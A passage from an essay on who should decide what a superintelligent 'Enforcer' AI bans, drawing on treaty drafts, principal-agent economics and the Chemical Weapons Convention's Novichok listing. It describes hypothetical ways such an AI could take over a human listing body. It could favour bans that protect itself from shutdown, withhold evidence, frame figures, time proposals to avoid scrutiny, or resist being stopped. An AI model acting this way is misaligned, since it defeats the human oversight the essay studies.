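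The inhibition against unpopular actions gives people some protection. If nine in ten people would object to a ban on the self-copying water filters, the Nanny should not impose it, and if as many later came to oppose a ban already in force, the Nanny should stop enforcing it. But if only 55 per cent would object, that is probably not a strong majority, and the Nanny could impose a ban that would lose a referendum. Bostrom argues for very strong enforcement only against activities that a very large majority condemns, whereas Goertzel's rule lets the Nanny act unless a large majority objects. Under Goertzel's rule, the Nanny therefore decides every question on which people are fairly evenly divided.

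Nobody votes, either. The Nanny predicts what people would think of an action if they knew about it, and it can do this for actions it never tells them about. If it predicts wrongly, they may not find out. The prediction also depends on what the Nanny assumes they would be told, because people who had heard mainly about grey goo would probably answer differently from people who had heard mainly about clean water. And because the rule only restrains the Nanny, people can't use it to get a dangerous technology banned. Their veto covers only the most unpopular actions, and it works only if the Nanny predicts their opinions well and gives the rule enough weight against its other goals.

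The 200-year limit restores less human control than it seems to. Goertzel says the number is somewhat arbitrary. He chose the word "nanny" because a nanny eventually leaves, but this one would hand over control to a more intelligent AI. If nobody knew how to build a good one by then, he suggests that people might launch the Nanny again for another couple of centuries. He answers only "Oops" to the objection that somebody might find a fatal flaw shortly after the launch, when nobody could undo the mistake.

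He admits that the Nanny might misinterpret the open-mindedness goal too. He calls the whole scheme odious but defends it by arguing that the realistic alternatives may be worse.

### A treaty body run by people

Experts can also have a large say over a list without a machine in charge. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that expects superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone, has drafted a treaty that would give experts this role. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would prohibit training an AI model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations. It would also restrict research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify.

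A technical body would decide what counts as restricted research. One of its divisions would interpret the categories and sort research into "controlled" work, which governments must monitor, and "prohibited" work, which they must prevent. It could also modify the definitions as the field changed. If waiting would be dangerous, the body's head could change the boundaries immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless an executive council approved it. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, and each could veto the technical body's decisions.

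States would do most of the inspecting. Training runs above 10²² operations would need written approval from both American and Chinese on-site inspectors. Both countries would also run their own verification, and the technical body would have to give them everything it learned, unfiltered. Inspecting a suspected secret site would require the whole council's agreement.

States would also enforce the bans. Each government would punish researchers who broke the rules on its territory. If a state was trying to build superintelligence, other states could use sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force against it, and the council would review their actions afterward. The technical body could therefore interpret the rules and provisionally list technologies, while enforcement stayed with governments.

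*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* makes it easier for the experts' proposals to be adopted. This related draft was published online to accompany *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two MIRI researchers. If its fifteen-member council could not agree within 24 hours, a majority of those present and voting would decide whether to keep an emergency change. The quorum is ten, so six votes could be enough, even if the United States and China were both opposed. Gromyko objected to the Baruch Plan partly because it would likewise have let other states outvote the Soviet Union.

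The annotations concede that world leaders may hesitate to give technical experts so much power, and that the experts may not trust politicians with difficult technical questions. The annotations also mention the option of using different procedures for different definitions, depending on how much each definition matters and how quickly technology might make it outdated. This would be one way to answer the question the consultants left open in 1946.

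### How far speed, secrecy and knowledge support the case

Bostrom warns that some discoveries may leave only hours or days for a response. This need for **speed** is a good reason to let somebody impose a ban first and seek approval afterwards, as the thirty-day rule in both drafts allows, but not to let the same body make the ban permanent. The Enforcer would need tighter limits on its emergency powers than a treaty official, however, because in thirty days it could destroy a laboratory's samples and notes as well as the laboratory itself, and a later vote couldn't restore them. Sealing the laboratory until the vote would usually be enough.

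Secrecy is a reason to keep the listing body small. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body shares all its information with two rival governments but protects it from most of the world, so a few trusted people can examine a dangerous entry. This argument is strongest for a technology that one person could build from a short description, because even a few readers might be too many. A machine that listed such a technology by itself could keep the secret completely, but nobody else could tell whether the entry described a real danger or something merely inconvenient for the machine.

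American law has already gone some way in this direction. Scher and colleagues recount that the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about atomic weapons secret by default and left a new commission to decide what people could safely publish. The rule can cover ideas that private citizens work out themselves, though applying it to those ideas may be unconstitutional. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could settle the question.

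The argument from knowledge is harder to answer. If the members of a listing body cannot follow the evidence, their vote may only add delay. One response, as with the consultants, is for people to define the danger in factual terms and let the best-informed body decide what fits the definition. For example, people could tell the Enforcer to ban any technology likely to cause devastation in Bostrom's sense.

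That would move some of the value judgements back to people, but deciding what counts as "likely" requires many others. A technology might have a one in ten chance of causing devastation within a decade, or a one in a million chance within a century, and it might save many lives in the meantime. People could set thresholds for combinations of risk and benefit, but they could hardly foresee every combination, and whoever decides the cases they missed has part of the listing power.

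### How a body widens its own mandate

A body that both writes and polices a list can extend its own reach, even without bad motives. In the 1946 plan for atomic power, the consultants calculated that for every kilowatt from a safe power station, the Authority's own dangerous plants would have to generate about one more while making the fuel, so the Authority would have supplied about half of the world's atomic power. Nations and companies could have supplied the rest from the safe stations, which the consultants considered only marginally safe. If the Authority had been free to reclassify those stations as dangerous, it could have acquired the whole industry, and few outsiders would have known enough about bombs to dispute its reasons.

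The consultants saw part of this danger. They thought a complete monopoly would be hard to live under and might lose the plan its public support, so they urged later negotiators to give the Authority only as much power as security required.

A mandate sometimes has to grow, though, which makes abuse hard to recognise. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train an AI model of a given ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. Their draft requires monitoring for any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At that rate, the limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year and to fewer than two after two years to give the same protection. Eventually it would cover ordinary home computers. They conclude that a ban on large training runs must come with a ban on the research that makes small ones dangerous, and they expect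 the research ban may later have to cover other approaches to AI.

Each step in this reasoning is plausible if one accepts the danger, but an overreaching agency could give the same reasons as an honest one. MIRI's annotated treaty acknowledges that overzealous officials could impose misguided restrictions that bring the public little or no benefit. Such restrictions can last a long time. Scher and colleagues note that the United States classed cryptography as a military article until 1996 and used the rule to hold back private companies from developing and using it, although the same techniques now protect online payments.

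The human-run designs have a remedy for this. Governments could have seized the Authority's plants, and the two members of MIRI's council can veto the technical body's decisions or dismiss its head. Nobody could do the same to a superintelligent Enforcer that did not want to be overruled. The planners of 1946 gave the best-informed body a large part in deciding what was dangerous, but not the force to impose its decisions on everyone else. Their reasoning therefore supports letting the Enforcer propose entries, and perhaps impose brief emergency bans, much more strongly than it supports letting the Enforcer decide what goes on the list.

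## The case that human listing would become a formality

People could keep the right to decide what goes on the list and still have little influence over it. The German sociologist Max Weber described this problem in early twentieth-century governments. He argued that a political master is an amateur facing trained officials, and that the officials normally have more power. He thought this was true whether the master was a king, an elected president, a parliament, or a whole people with referendums and the right to dismiss officials.

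Frederick the Great of Prussia issued decrees to abolish serfdom, but they had little effect because his officials ignored them as the passing ideas of a dilettante. Weber thought absolute monarchs were in some ways weaker than constitutional ones. A king with a parliament could learn from public criticism of the administration, whereas an absolute monarch heard only what his officials told him. Officials preferred this arrangement, kept far more secret than their work required, and resisted parliaments that tried to get information from outside experts.

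Weber did not think that being indispensable makes anyone powerful. Slave economies depended on slaves, who had no power. So the world's need for the Enforcer would not be enough to give it control of the list, but the Enforcer's knowledge might be. A king could replace one expert with another, while a listing body might find nobody who knew as much as the Enforcer.

### Formal and real authority

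Aghion and Tirole (1997) turned Weber's observation into a mathematical model in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. They were thinking mainly of companies, where shareholders have little control over directors and top executives often approve whatever their divisions propose. Their model shows when someone with the formal authority to decide lacks real authority over the decision.

In the model, a boss and a subordinate can carry out one of several projects, or none. They may prefer different projects. At first neither knows which projects are good, and neither wants to choose at random because some would be very harmful. Both study the projects. The boss learns all the facts about them with probability E, and the subordinate does with probability e.

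If the boss learns the facts, she picks the project she likes best, whatever the subordinate recommends. If she learns nothing but he does, she rubber-stamps his proposal, because choosing for herself might lead to something worse. The subordinate therefore decides, in effect, with probability (1 − E)e. If neither learns anything, they do nothing.

The same model applies if the boss is a listing body, the subordinate is the Enforcer, and the projects are possible entries on the list. A body of specialists in a familiar field, with an adviser about as good as they are, might have E = 0.9 and e = 0.9. The adviser then decides in (1 − 0.9) × 0.9, or 9 per cent, of cases. A body of diplomats advised by a superintelligent machine might have E = 0.05 and e = 0.99, and the machine would decide in 94 per cent of cases. These numbers are invented, but the two bodies have the same legal powers, and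 the adviser's share of decisions differs only because of how much each body and its adviser know.

Losing real authority does the boss little harm if the subordinate wants nearly the same things. Aghion and Tirole measure this agreement by α, the share of her best possible payoff that the boss can expect from the subordinate's favourite project. They note that the right to decide matters only when both sides know the facts, since otherwise whoever is informed gets their way. If both put in the same effort whoever holds the right, keeping it is therefore worth E × e × (1 − α) of the boss's best payoff, where E and e are the probabilities that the boss and the subordinate are informed.

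If the adviser's aims are very different from the listing body's (α = 0.3), the specialists' right to decide is worth 57 per cent of their best payoff, and the diplomats' right only about 3 per cent. The diplomats' formal authority therefore hardly protects them, even though they have the most to fear from such an adviser.

They would also have less reason to study. The boss's gain from studying is (1 − αe) of her best payoff, where e is the subordinate's chance of success, because she can still approve whatever the subordinate finds without studying herself. With α at 0.9, raising the subordinate's chance of success from 50 to 99 per cent cuts her gain from 55 to 11 per cent of that payoff. A better adviser therefore widens the gap in knowledge partly because the people it advises have good reason to stop studying.

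The size of a world listing body and its workload would make its approval more of a formality. A boss with many subordinates has less attention for each and approves more bad projects. The listing body could have the same problem, since the Enforcer might find thousands of dangerous techniques a year. When many partners share the benefit of a decision, each also has less reason to investigate, so a larger body does less checking in total unless studying gets much harder the more each member does. Conflicts of interest can help, because members who distrust one another have more reason to do their own research and to veto proposals. But Aghion and Tirole add that a subordinate may be able to play such members off against one another.

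The boss will also check less thoroughly when there is less time to act, and if she trusts the subordinate enough she may not check at all. Aghion and Tirole suggest, without working it out, that a subordinate whose project would displease the boss might hold it back until she had little time to examine it. The Enforcer could similarly wait to report a danger until only a few hours remained to act. A listing body that suspected this could be more skeptical of late proposals, but it still would not have time to investigate them.

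A boss who knows less than her subordinate can still protect herself if his evidence is "hard", meaning that she can easily verify it once she sees it. She can refuse to approve anything until he has ruled out the options that would harm her. Whether a listing body could do this with the Enforcer depends on how easily its members could verify the Enforcer's evidence. They could watch a laboratory test, but they might have to take a simulation of the world's ecosystems on trust.

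It would also be hard to tell from the voting record whether a listing body had lost its real authority. A body that approves every proposal may be a rubber stamp, or the Enforcer may be proposing only entries that it knows will pass. In the second case, the members have a great deal of influence without ever having to reject a proposal. Aghion and Tirole warn that counting how often a boss overrules her subordinates misses this kind of self-censorship.

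### When the panel and the Enforcer disagree

The boss in this model knows either everything or nothing. A real panel would know something about most technologies and sometimes disagree with the Enforcer.

Suppose the panel judges correctly 80 per cent of the time whether a technology is dangerous enough to list, and the Enforcer 99 per cent of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent and that half of the technologies they consider are dangerous. Out of 1,000 dangerous technologies, the Enforcer says "list" for 990, and the panel wrongly disagrees about 198 of these. Out of 1,000 harmless ones, the Enforcer wrongly says "list" for 10, and the panel rightly disagrees about 8. So when the Enforcer says "list" and the panel disagrees, the Enforcer is right in 198 of 206 cases, or about 96 per cent.

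A panel that cares only about accuracy will therefore defer to the Enforcer, both when the Enforcer would list a technology and the panel would not, and when the reverse is true. The panel's vote then never changes the result. Nobody has to deceive or threaten the members for this to happen, because they have noticed that they are usually wrong when they disagree with the Enforcer.

The result changes if the panel has reason to doubt the Enforcer's motives. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance in each case that the Enforcer says "list" regardless of the facts, perhaps because the technology could be used to switch it off. It will then say "list" for 109 of the 1,000 harmless technologies instead of 10. When the panel disagrees, the Enforcer is right only 69 per cent of the time. If the chance is 25 per cent, that figure falls to 49 per cent, and the panel should trust its own judgement even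 though it is a much worse judge. The break-even chance is about 24 per cent.

A panel with these doubts about listing can still believe the Enforcer when it says a technology is safe, because a bias towards bans would not lead it to call a dangerous technology safe. A panel that instead suspects the Enforcer of protecting its builders' projects should doubt its assurances and trust its warnings. To get much value from dissent, members need some idea of which way the Enforcer might be biased, rather than just a general distrust of it.

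The assumption that half the technologies are dangerous also matters a great deal. If only one in a hundred is dangerous, even an honest Enforcer is right only 20 per cent of the time when it recommends listing a technology and the panel disagrees. Harmless technologies are so common that its rare mistakes about them outnumber the dangers the panel misses. In that case, an accurate panel should keep its own view.

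But a panel might reasonably care about more than accuracy. Even a 20 per cent chance of danger justifies a ban if missing a real danger is more than four times as bad as banning something harmless, and missing a technology that could end civilisation is presumably far worse than that. A panel this cautious would become a rubber stamp again. An Enforcer with bad motives could also exploit its caution, since a sufficiently frightened panel will approve almost any ban the Enforcer recommends.

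The calculation also assumes that the panel's errors are independent of the Enforcer's. If the members get most of their evidence from the Enforcer, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and their agreement will be weak evidence that the Enforcer is right.

None of this applies to disagreements about values. In the earlier water filter example, the members accepted the same figures and still disagreed about whether to allow the filters. The Enforcer's 99 per cent accuracy gives them no reason to adopt its view, because its record concerns factual questions. But a member may not be sure whether her objection rests on the facts or on her values, and the Enforcer could treat every objection as a factual mistake and offer to correct it.

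### Taking advice or handing over the decision

If its vote changes so little, the listing body might do better to give up the vote. Economists have shown that an uninformed person can gain by letting a biased expert decide instead of asking for advice, because the advice would convey less than the expert knows.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed what happens when an expert with an interest in the outcome advises the person making the decision. They found that the expert knows the exact value but effectively reports only a range that contains it.

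Ottaviani's *The Economics of Advice* (2000) applied this theory to financial advisers and worked through a simple case. Adapted to the Enforcer, the case uses a scale from 0 (no restriction) to 1 (a complete ban). Each technology has a level of restriction, x, that is right by the listing body's standards and is equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale. Only the Enforcer knows x. The listing body wants the restriction to equal x, but the Enforcer always wants it to be 0.1 stricter. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual restriction and the one it wants.

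If the listing body believed exact reports, the Enforcer would add 0.1 to all of them. The listing body would learn to subtract 0.1, the Enforcer would add more, and soon the reports would be uninformative. The Enforcer can still be credible if it reports less precisely. With a bias of 0.1, it can say whether x is below or above 0.3, and the listing body then chooses the middle of that range, 0.15 or 0.65. If x is exactly 0.3, the Enforcer would like a restriction of 0.4, which is equally far from both. If x is lower, the Enforcer prefers 0.15, and if x is higher, it prefers 0.65, so it has no reason to lie.

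The Enforcer's advice is honest but imprecise, so the listing body treats a technology that needs a restriction of 0.35 the same as one that needs 0.95. Its average loss is 0.031, which is lower than the 0.083 it would lose by ignoring the Enforcer and always choosing 0.5. But if it let the Enforcer decide, the Enforcer would use all of its information and make every restriction just 0.1 too strict, for a loss of 0.1 squared, or 0.010.

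The table gives the listing body's average loss for different biases. The last column gives the loss when the listing body lets the Enforcer decide but sets the best possible upper limit on how strict the Enforcer can be.

| Enforcer's bias | Listing body decides after advice | Enforcer decides | Enforcer decides up to a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
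| 0.2 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |

Once the bias reaches 0.25, the Enforcer can't give credible advice. The listing body still does slightly better by letting the Enforcer decide than by deciding itself, until the bias passes about 0.29. When the two sides nearly agree, handing over the decision is many times better than asking for advice.

The economist Wouter Dessein extended the comparison to a wider range of cases in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002). He found that a boss should generally hand over the decision unless the conflict of interest is large compared with her uncertainty. He also found that keeping a veto usually makes her worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. This weakens the case for having the Enforcer propose entries and people approve them, because a power of approval is a veto.

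Other economists have reached different results by changing the assumptions. *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication* (Marino 2007) showed that delegation loses its advantage over a veto in another reasonable model. In Deimen and Szalay's (2017) model, the expert chooses what to learn about. An expert who will make the decision learns only what helps it choose what it wants. An expert who has to advise someone else knows that the listener will discount such information, so in some cases it gathers information that is equally useful to both. The listener is then better off keeping the decision than handing it over. An Enforcer that needed a vote to ban the water filters might investigate how many lives they would save, while one that could ban them by itself might investigate only how they could escape.

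The case for handing over the decision also depends on assumptions that an Enforcer would probably violate. The listing body in the example knows the bias is exactly 0.1. If it instead thought there was a three in four chance of this and a one in four chance that the Enforcer would ban everything completely, its expected loss from handing over the decision would be 0.091, which is worse than ignoring the Enforcer altogether. The losses in the example are also mild. The worst mistake is to ban a harmless technology or allow one that deserved a ban, and the listing body can go on to the next decision afterwards.

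Most importantly, a boss in an ordinary company can usually take back a power she has delegated. Aghion and Tirole describe a compromise in which the subordinate acts without prior approval and the boss can stop him later at some loss to herself, much as a legislature can impeach a president. She will stop him only if she would lose more by letting him continue. Stopping a superintelligent Enforcer that did not want to stop could do more harm than almost any single bad entry on the list, and might be impossible. If the listing body delegated one decision to the Enforcer, it might therefore lose control of all the others.

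### How influence would pass to the Enforcer

Even if the listing body never delegates anything, the Enforcer could gain control of the list through its ordinary work as an adviser.

Part of the Enforcer's influence would come from choosing what to propose. Suppose the listing body must accept or reject each proposal as it stands, and rejection leaves the technology unrestricted. On the same scale from 0 to 1, its members think a technology needs a restriction of 0.4. They will accept anything up to 0.8, because 0.8 is as far from 0.4 as 0 is. If the Enforcer proposes 0.79, they will willingly vote for nearly twice the restriction they want. They could avoid this if they were able to amend the proposal and knew enough to write a better one. They could do nothing about a dangerous technology that the Enforcer never mentioned.

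The Enforcer could also withhold evidence, and keeping the final decision in human hands might give it a reason to, unless its builders had trained it to value openness for its own sake. In Aghion and Tirole's model of formal and real authority, a subordinate who helps his boss learn the facts makes it more likely that she will overrule him. He gains by helping only if the value to him of her favourite project, as a share of the value of his own favourite, exceeds his chance of learning the facts himself. If the Enforcer had a 99 per cent chance of learning them, it would gain by helping only if the listing body's choice were worth more than 99 per cent as much to it as its own. An independent subordinate has no such reason for secrecy, since the boss can't overrule him.

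An Enforcer that hid evidence could say, correctly, that it should keep some instructions for catastrophic weapons secret, even from most members of the listing body. The officials Weber described also had good reasons for secrecy in diplomacy and military planning, but they extended it to matters where it mainly protected them from criticism. Without seeing the hidden evidence, members could not easily tell whether the Enforcer needed to withhold it or just found it convenient.

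**Framing** requires no secrecy. The Enforcer could truthfully tell the members that in any given year there is a 99.99 per cent chance that the water filters cause no disaster, or that there is about a 1 per cent chance of a disaster that kills a billion people within the next century. Both statements follow from the same estimate, but the members would probably be more willing to ban the filters after hearing the second. The Enforcer could also present the choice as a complete ban or no restriction, and leave out the option of licensing a few laboratories.

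Exaggeration may work even if many people see through it. Ottaviani also considers an adviser who knows that some listeners will believe whatever it says. In one equilibrium, the adviser overstates the truth by its bias divided by the share of believers. With a bias of 0.1, it reports figures that are 0.2 too high if half the audience are believers, and 0.5 too high if only a fifth are. The sceptics subtract the exaggeration and learn the exact truth, while the believers accept the inflated figures. Ottaviani's listeners each make their own decisions, as investors do. Members of a listing body would vote on the same decision, so the believers' mistakes could bind everyone.

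Experiments could test whether people would catch an adviser doing these things. But their chances depend on having their own experts, and the Enforcer's existence could make such experts rare.

### The decay of human expertise

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could permanently lose control of their economies, cultures and governments without any machine seizing power. They think institutions have served people fairly well partly because those institutions needed workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. States funded largely by oil depend less on their citizens' taxes and tend to respond less to what citizens want. If AI systems did most of the work, many more institutions might come to resemble these states.

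Kulveit and colleagues argue that when people expect machines to take over a task, they have less reason to learn it, and companies have less reason to train them. Human skill therefore starts to decline before the machines are ready, which increases the need to rely on them. They call this "anticipatory disinvestment". The listing body could lose expertise in the same way. A student might need ten years of training to assess the Enforcer's proposals on synthetic biology, and if the listing body always approves those proposals, she has good reason to study something else.

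In the earlier formula, the listing body's chance of learning the facts would fall over time. If that chance starts at 30 per cent and the Enforcer's stays at 99 per cent, the Enforcer at first decides in 69 per cent of cases. Once the listing body's chance falls to 5 per cent, the Enforcer decides in 94 per cent, even though nobody has changed the rules.

A ban speeds up this decline because it stops people from working on the technology they need to understand. The American consultants of 1946 wanted their Authority to research atomic explosives for a similar reason. If the listing body bans self-copying machines, the last chemists who worked on them will have retired within about forty years. If someone then proposes lifting the ban, perhaps because a good defence now exists, only the Enforcer will know enough to say whether this is safe. The members would gradually lose the ability to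 judge whether an entry should be removed, even if they could still judge new ones.

Kulveit and colleagues expect something like this in politics generally. Elections and parliaments might continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. The systems' reasoning might be too complicated for people to review, and the reviewers might depend on other AI systems. These are predictions about where incentives lead. The paper illustrates them with historical examples but does not measure how quickly people would lose influence.

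Formal authority can long outlast real authority. Every act of the British Parliament still needs the monarch's assent, and no monarch has refused it since 1708. But monarchs lost their real power through open conflict, not through a quiet decline in their expertise. Parliament's side executed Charles I in 1649 after a civil war, and James II fled the country in 1688. People might also fight over who decides which technologies to list.

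Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the main thing missing from the theory of gradual disempowerment is resistance. He objects that its feedback loops all make matters worse, as if people would not organise against the process. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike partly to get rules on the use of AI. Jedlička thinks people who lose their jobs to AI may be better at organising than earlier workers, because many are highly skilled. He also expects countries with different laws and institutions to adopt AI differently, which makes a uniform worldwide outcome less likely.

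Differences between countries could help a listing body more than protests would. A government that distrusted the country where the Enforcer was built would have a strong reason to pay for its own scientists, even if they rarely found a mistake. One government with good scientists could warn the rest of the listing body about a doubtful proposal, but the other members would have to decide whether the warning was honest or served that government's interests.

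Protest seems a weaker safeguard. Jedlička himself notes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. The textile workers also knew what they were losing, since they could see the looms. A listing body that approves a long series of sensible bans gives the public nothing obvious to protest, even if its members stopped understanding the proposals years ago.

A different reply is that handing decisions to machines might be good. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical response to Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that refusing to hand control to AI systems with the right aims could be a grave mistake. It also suggests that people could deal with the problems of gradual disempowerment as they arise.

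The first of these points is correct but incomplete. If the Enforcer wants almost exactly what the listing body wants, approving all its proposals does very little harm, and overruling it will usually make things worse. But to find out whether its aims match theirs, the listing body's members would need to understand at least some of its proposals well enough to notice a bad one. If they waited for problems to emerge, they might then need ten years to train people who could investigate, and they would have to ask the Enforcer to teach them.

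## How the Chemical Weapons Convention divides listing from enforcement

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a worldwide ban that already assigns listing and enforcement to different bodies. It came into force in April 1997 and forbids its members, 193 states by 2019, to develop, make, stockpile or use chemical weapons. An annex lists toxic chemicals and their ingredients in three schedules. The first additions to that list took effect in 2020, after a poisoning in England with a nerve agent that was not on it. Most of the governments deciding whether to list the agent knew far less about it than whoever made it, so the episode is a useful test of how a listing body copes when others know more than it does.

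### Who does what

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the Convention. It has three organs, according to DJILP, the website of the *Denver Journal of International Law and Policy*. The Conference of the States Parties, which includes every member state, oversees compliance and responds to violations. The Executive Council has 41 rotating members. The Technical Secretariat is the permanent staff under a Director-General. Its inspectors visit chemical plants and weapons sites, and its experts help the Director-General evaluate proposals to change the schedules.

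Outside scientists sit on a Scientific Advisory Board. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology* (2012), the Board exists so that the Director-General can give specialised advice to the Conference and the Council. Its members can recommend a change to the schedules, but they can't formally propose one or vote on it. Treaties on drugs and pollutants give their scientists a more regular role in listing.

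The Board couldn't even settle what the existing entries meant, as a long dispute about salts shows. Some listed chemicals can exist as a base or as a salt, and the two forms are generally about equally toxic. The negotiators wrote "and corresponding salts" after some entries but not others. In 1998 most of the Board's members recommended treating both forms alike. Meetings of government experts in 2000 and 2004 did not support this recommendation, which the Board was still repeating in 2012. One affected entry is saxitoxin, a shellfish poison. The registry number in the schedule is for the base, although a weapons programme had once used a salt.

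A 2011 Secretariat paper found that covering all salts would add the most paperwork for Schedule 3 chemicals, which industry uses widely. Governments may therefore have been concerned about the burden on industry rather than disputing the chemistry. They kept the power to interpret the entries, even on a point the scientists considered technical.

Enforcement also depends mostly on governments. OPCW inspectors check what states declare, but they can't arrest or fine anyone. Each member state must make the banned activities crimes under its own law and prosecute the people who commit them. When a state breaks the Convention, the Conference can suspend its rights, recommend that other states take measures against it, and bring grave cases to the UN Security Council.

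### How the schedules change

The rules for changing the list are in the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV*. An amendment to the main text of the treaty fails if a single state votes against it. The negotiators made the schedules easier to change, because they regarded such changes as technical. The procedure has six steps:

1. Any member state may send the Director-General a proposal, with the information needed to judge it. Other states and the Director-General may add information.
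2. Within 60 days the Director-General evaluates what the change would mean for the Convention and tells all members.
3. Within 90 days of receiving the proposal, the Executive Council recommends that states adopt or reject it, and explains why.
4. States then have 90 days to object to the recommendation. If none does, it becomes the decision.
5. If even one state objects, the Conference decides at its next session. It looks for consensus first and otherwise needs a two-thirds majority of the members voting.
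6. An approved change takes effect for every member 180 days after the Director-General announces the approval, unless the Council or the Conference chooses another period.

A proposal that nobody opposes can therefore take about 360 days. A state that objects can delay a change but can't veto it, and must accept the change if it loses the vote. In 1946, Gromyko refused to let other countries outvote the Soviet Union on atomic energy. By joining the Convention, Russia and the other members accepted that they could lose a vote on the list.

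Only a state can propose a change to the schedules, so the Director-General cannot propose filling a gap in them, even though the Director-General's staff includes many of the people best placed to notice one.

### The Novichok case

In 2008 Vil Mirzayanov, a former Soviet scientist, published a book claiming that Soviet scientists had investigated a class of nerve agents called Novichoks and that these agents were highly toxic. The Scientific Advisory Board considered his claims while preparing for the Convention's five-yearly review in 2013. It found very little in the open literature, and nothing in peer-reviewed journals that confirmed the agents' existence or properties. In his remarks on the *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology*, the Board's chair, Stefan Mogl (2013), said it had "insufficient information" to comment. Some outside observers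 had proposed revising the schedules, but the Board did not recommend it.

The Board was right about the state of the published evidence. But scientists in secret weapons programmes don't publish their work in peer-reviewed journals, so a listing body that waits for peer-reviewed evidence will take longest to list the most carefully hidden chemicals.

On 4 March 2018 Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter fell ill from a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. Britain told the Executive Council that Russia was very probably implicated, and accused Russia of failing for years to declare weapons programmes dating from the 1970s. Russia called the accusations unfounded. An OPCW team took its own samples, and independent laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. On 30 June the same chemical poisoned people in nearby Amesbury, and one of them died.

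The most detailed account of what followed is Alexander Kelle's *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (2022). Kelle worked at the OPCW until the end of 2019. He writes that in April 2018 Guatemala asked whether the attack might lead states to use the procedure for changing the schedules. Russia recommended that the Director-General draft a decision. Governments that made such calls did not fully realize that a member state had to submit the proposal, and none submitted one until October.

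Meanwhile the Director-General asked the Board to study new types of nerve agent and asked all member states for information. Only Russia publicly acknowledged replying. It sent published papers and patents, many of which it had already cited as signs that Western countries might have invented the agents. Kelle says the papers could not support that claim. The Board found that published descriptions of the molecules contradicted one another. It found no verifiable data on how toxic the agents were, how to treat victims, or what equipment would detect the agents or protect people from them. It advised states to consider changing the schedules and urged them to share what they knew without helping anyone make the agents.

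If Britain was right, the listing body therefore lacked facts that one of its members had held for decades. Russia's counter-accusation put Western governments under the same suspicion. Nobody could force either side to hand over its files, and both had a reason to withhold them because detailed knowledge of the agents might look like proof of having made them.

### Two proposals and 600 days

On 16 October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands jointly proposed adding two families of chemicals to Schedule 1, the convention's most tightly controlled list. Each molecule has four positions that can hold chains of up to ten carbon atoms, and there are 879 such chains, leaving aside those that contain rings. Two of the positions can also hold a single hydrogen atom, which makes 880 options for each. The other two are interchangeable, so they allow 879 × 880 ÷ 2, or 386,760, different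 pairs. Multiplying 880 × 880 × 386,760 gives about 300 billion possible molecules.

As examples, the proposers chose molecules with the longest chains allowed in each family. Nobody had linked these molecules to Novichoks in the open literature. Diplomats said in speeches, but not in the proposal, that the Salisbury agent belonged to one of the families. Whatever the proposers intended, inspectors could learn from the entry what to control, but other readers could not learn which of the 300 billion molecules worked as a weapon. A broad listing can therefore partly solve the problem that naming a dangerous technology may help people find it.

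Russia objected that families this broad might include substances of fairly low toxicity, and that two families might still miss some agents. At the end of November it submitted its own package of five groups. The package covered seven molecules of one general type, compared with billions in the joint proposal. The Director-General's evaluation found no obstacle to the joint proposal but concluded that one of the Russian groups, containing 14 chemicals, did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1.

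The Council recommended the joint proposal by consensus on 14 January 2019. Russia dissociated itself from the decision but did not block it. On 25 February the Council voted to reject the Russian package, largely because of the group of 14. On 9 April Russia objected to the first decision and Burundi to the second, which sent both proposals to the Conference. Over the following months Russia dropped the group of 14. It also wanted to merge the two proposals, but the other three countries refused. On 27 November the Conference adopted both by consensus, in Kelle's phrase "under a single gavel stroke".

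The Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2023) contains the official texts, which mention each objection but identify the objector only as "a State Party". The Director-General announced the decisions on 10 December, and the OPCW (2019) gave 7 June 2020 as the date the new Schedule 1 would take effect, 600 days after the joint proposal. Without the objection, the change could have taken about 360 days.

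The governments adopted everything that had passed the Director-General's evaluation and, in the end, nothing that had failed it. As Aghion and Tirole warn, a match between advice and votes is weak evidence that the voters approved the advice without checking it. This evaluation was also unusually easy to check, because the Director-General applied written criteria to named chemicals and several governments had chemists who could repeat the exercise. Russia had every reason to look for a mistake and eventually gave up the point.

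The rivalry that slowed the decision also improved the scrutiny, because each side had the expertise and motive to find fault with the other's proposal. The final list covers more than either side first proposed, although one proposed group was left out. An Enforcer would face similar scrutiny only if several governments kept their own experts.

Even after the vote, the listing body knew little about the four new entries. The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by a working group of the Scientific Advisory Board, notes that public information on them is still scarce. This makes it hard for the OPCW to choose suitable protective and detection equipment. To list a chemical, governments need to know only roughly what it is and that it is dangerous, but they need to know much more to defend people against it.

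### The ban is wider than the list

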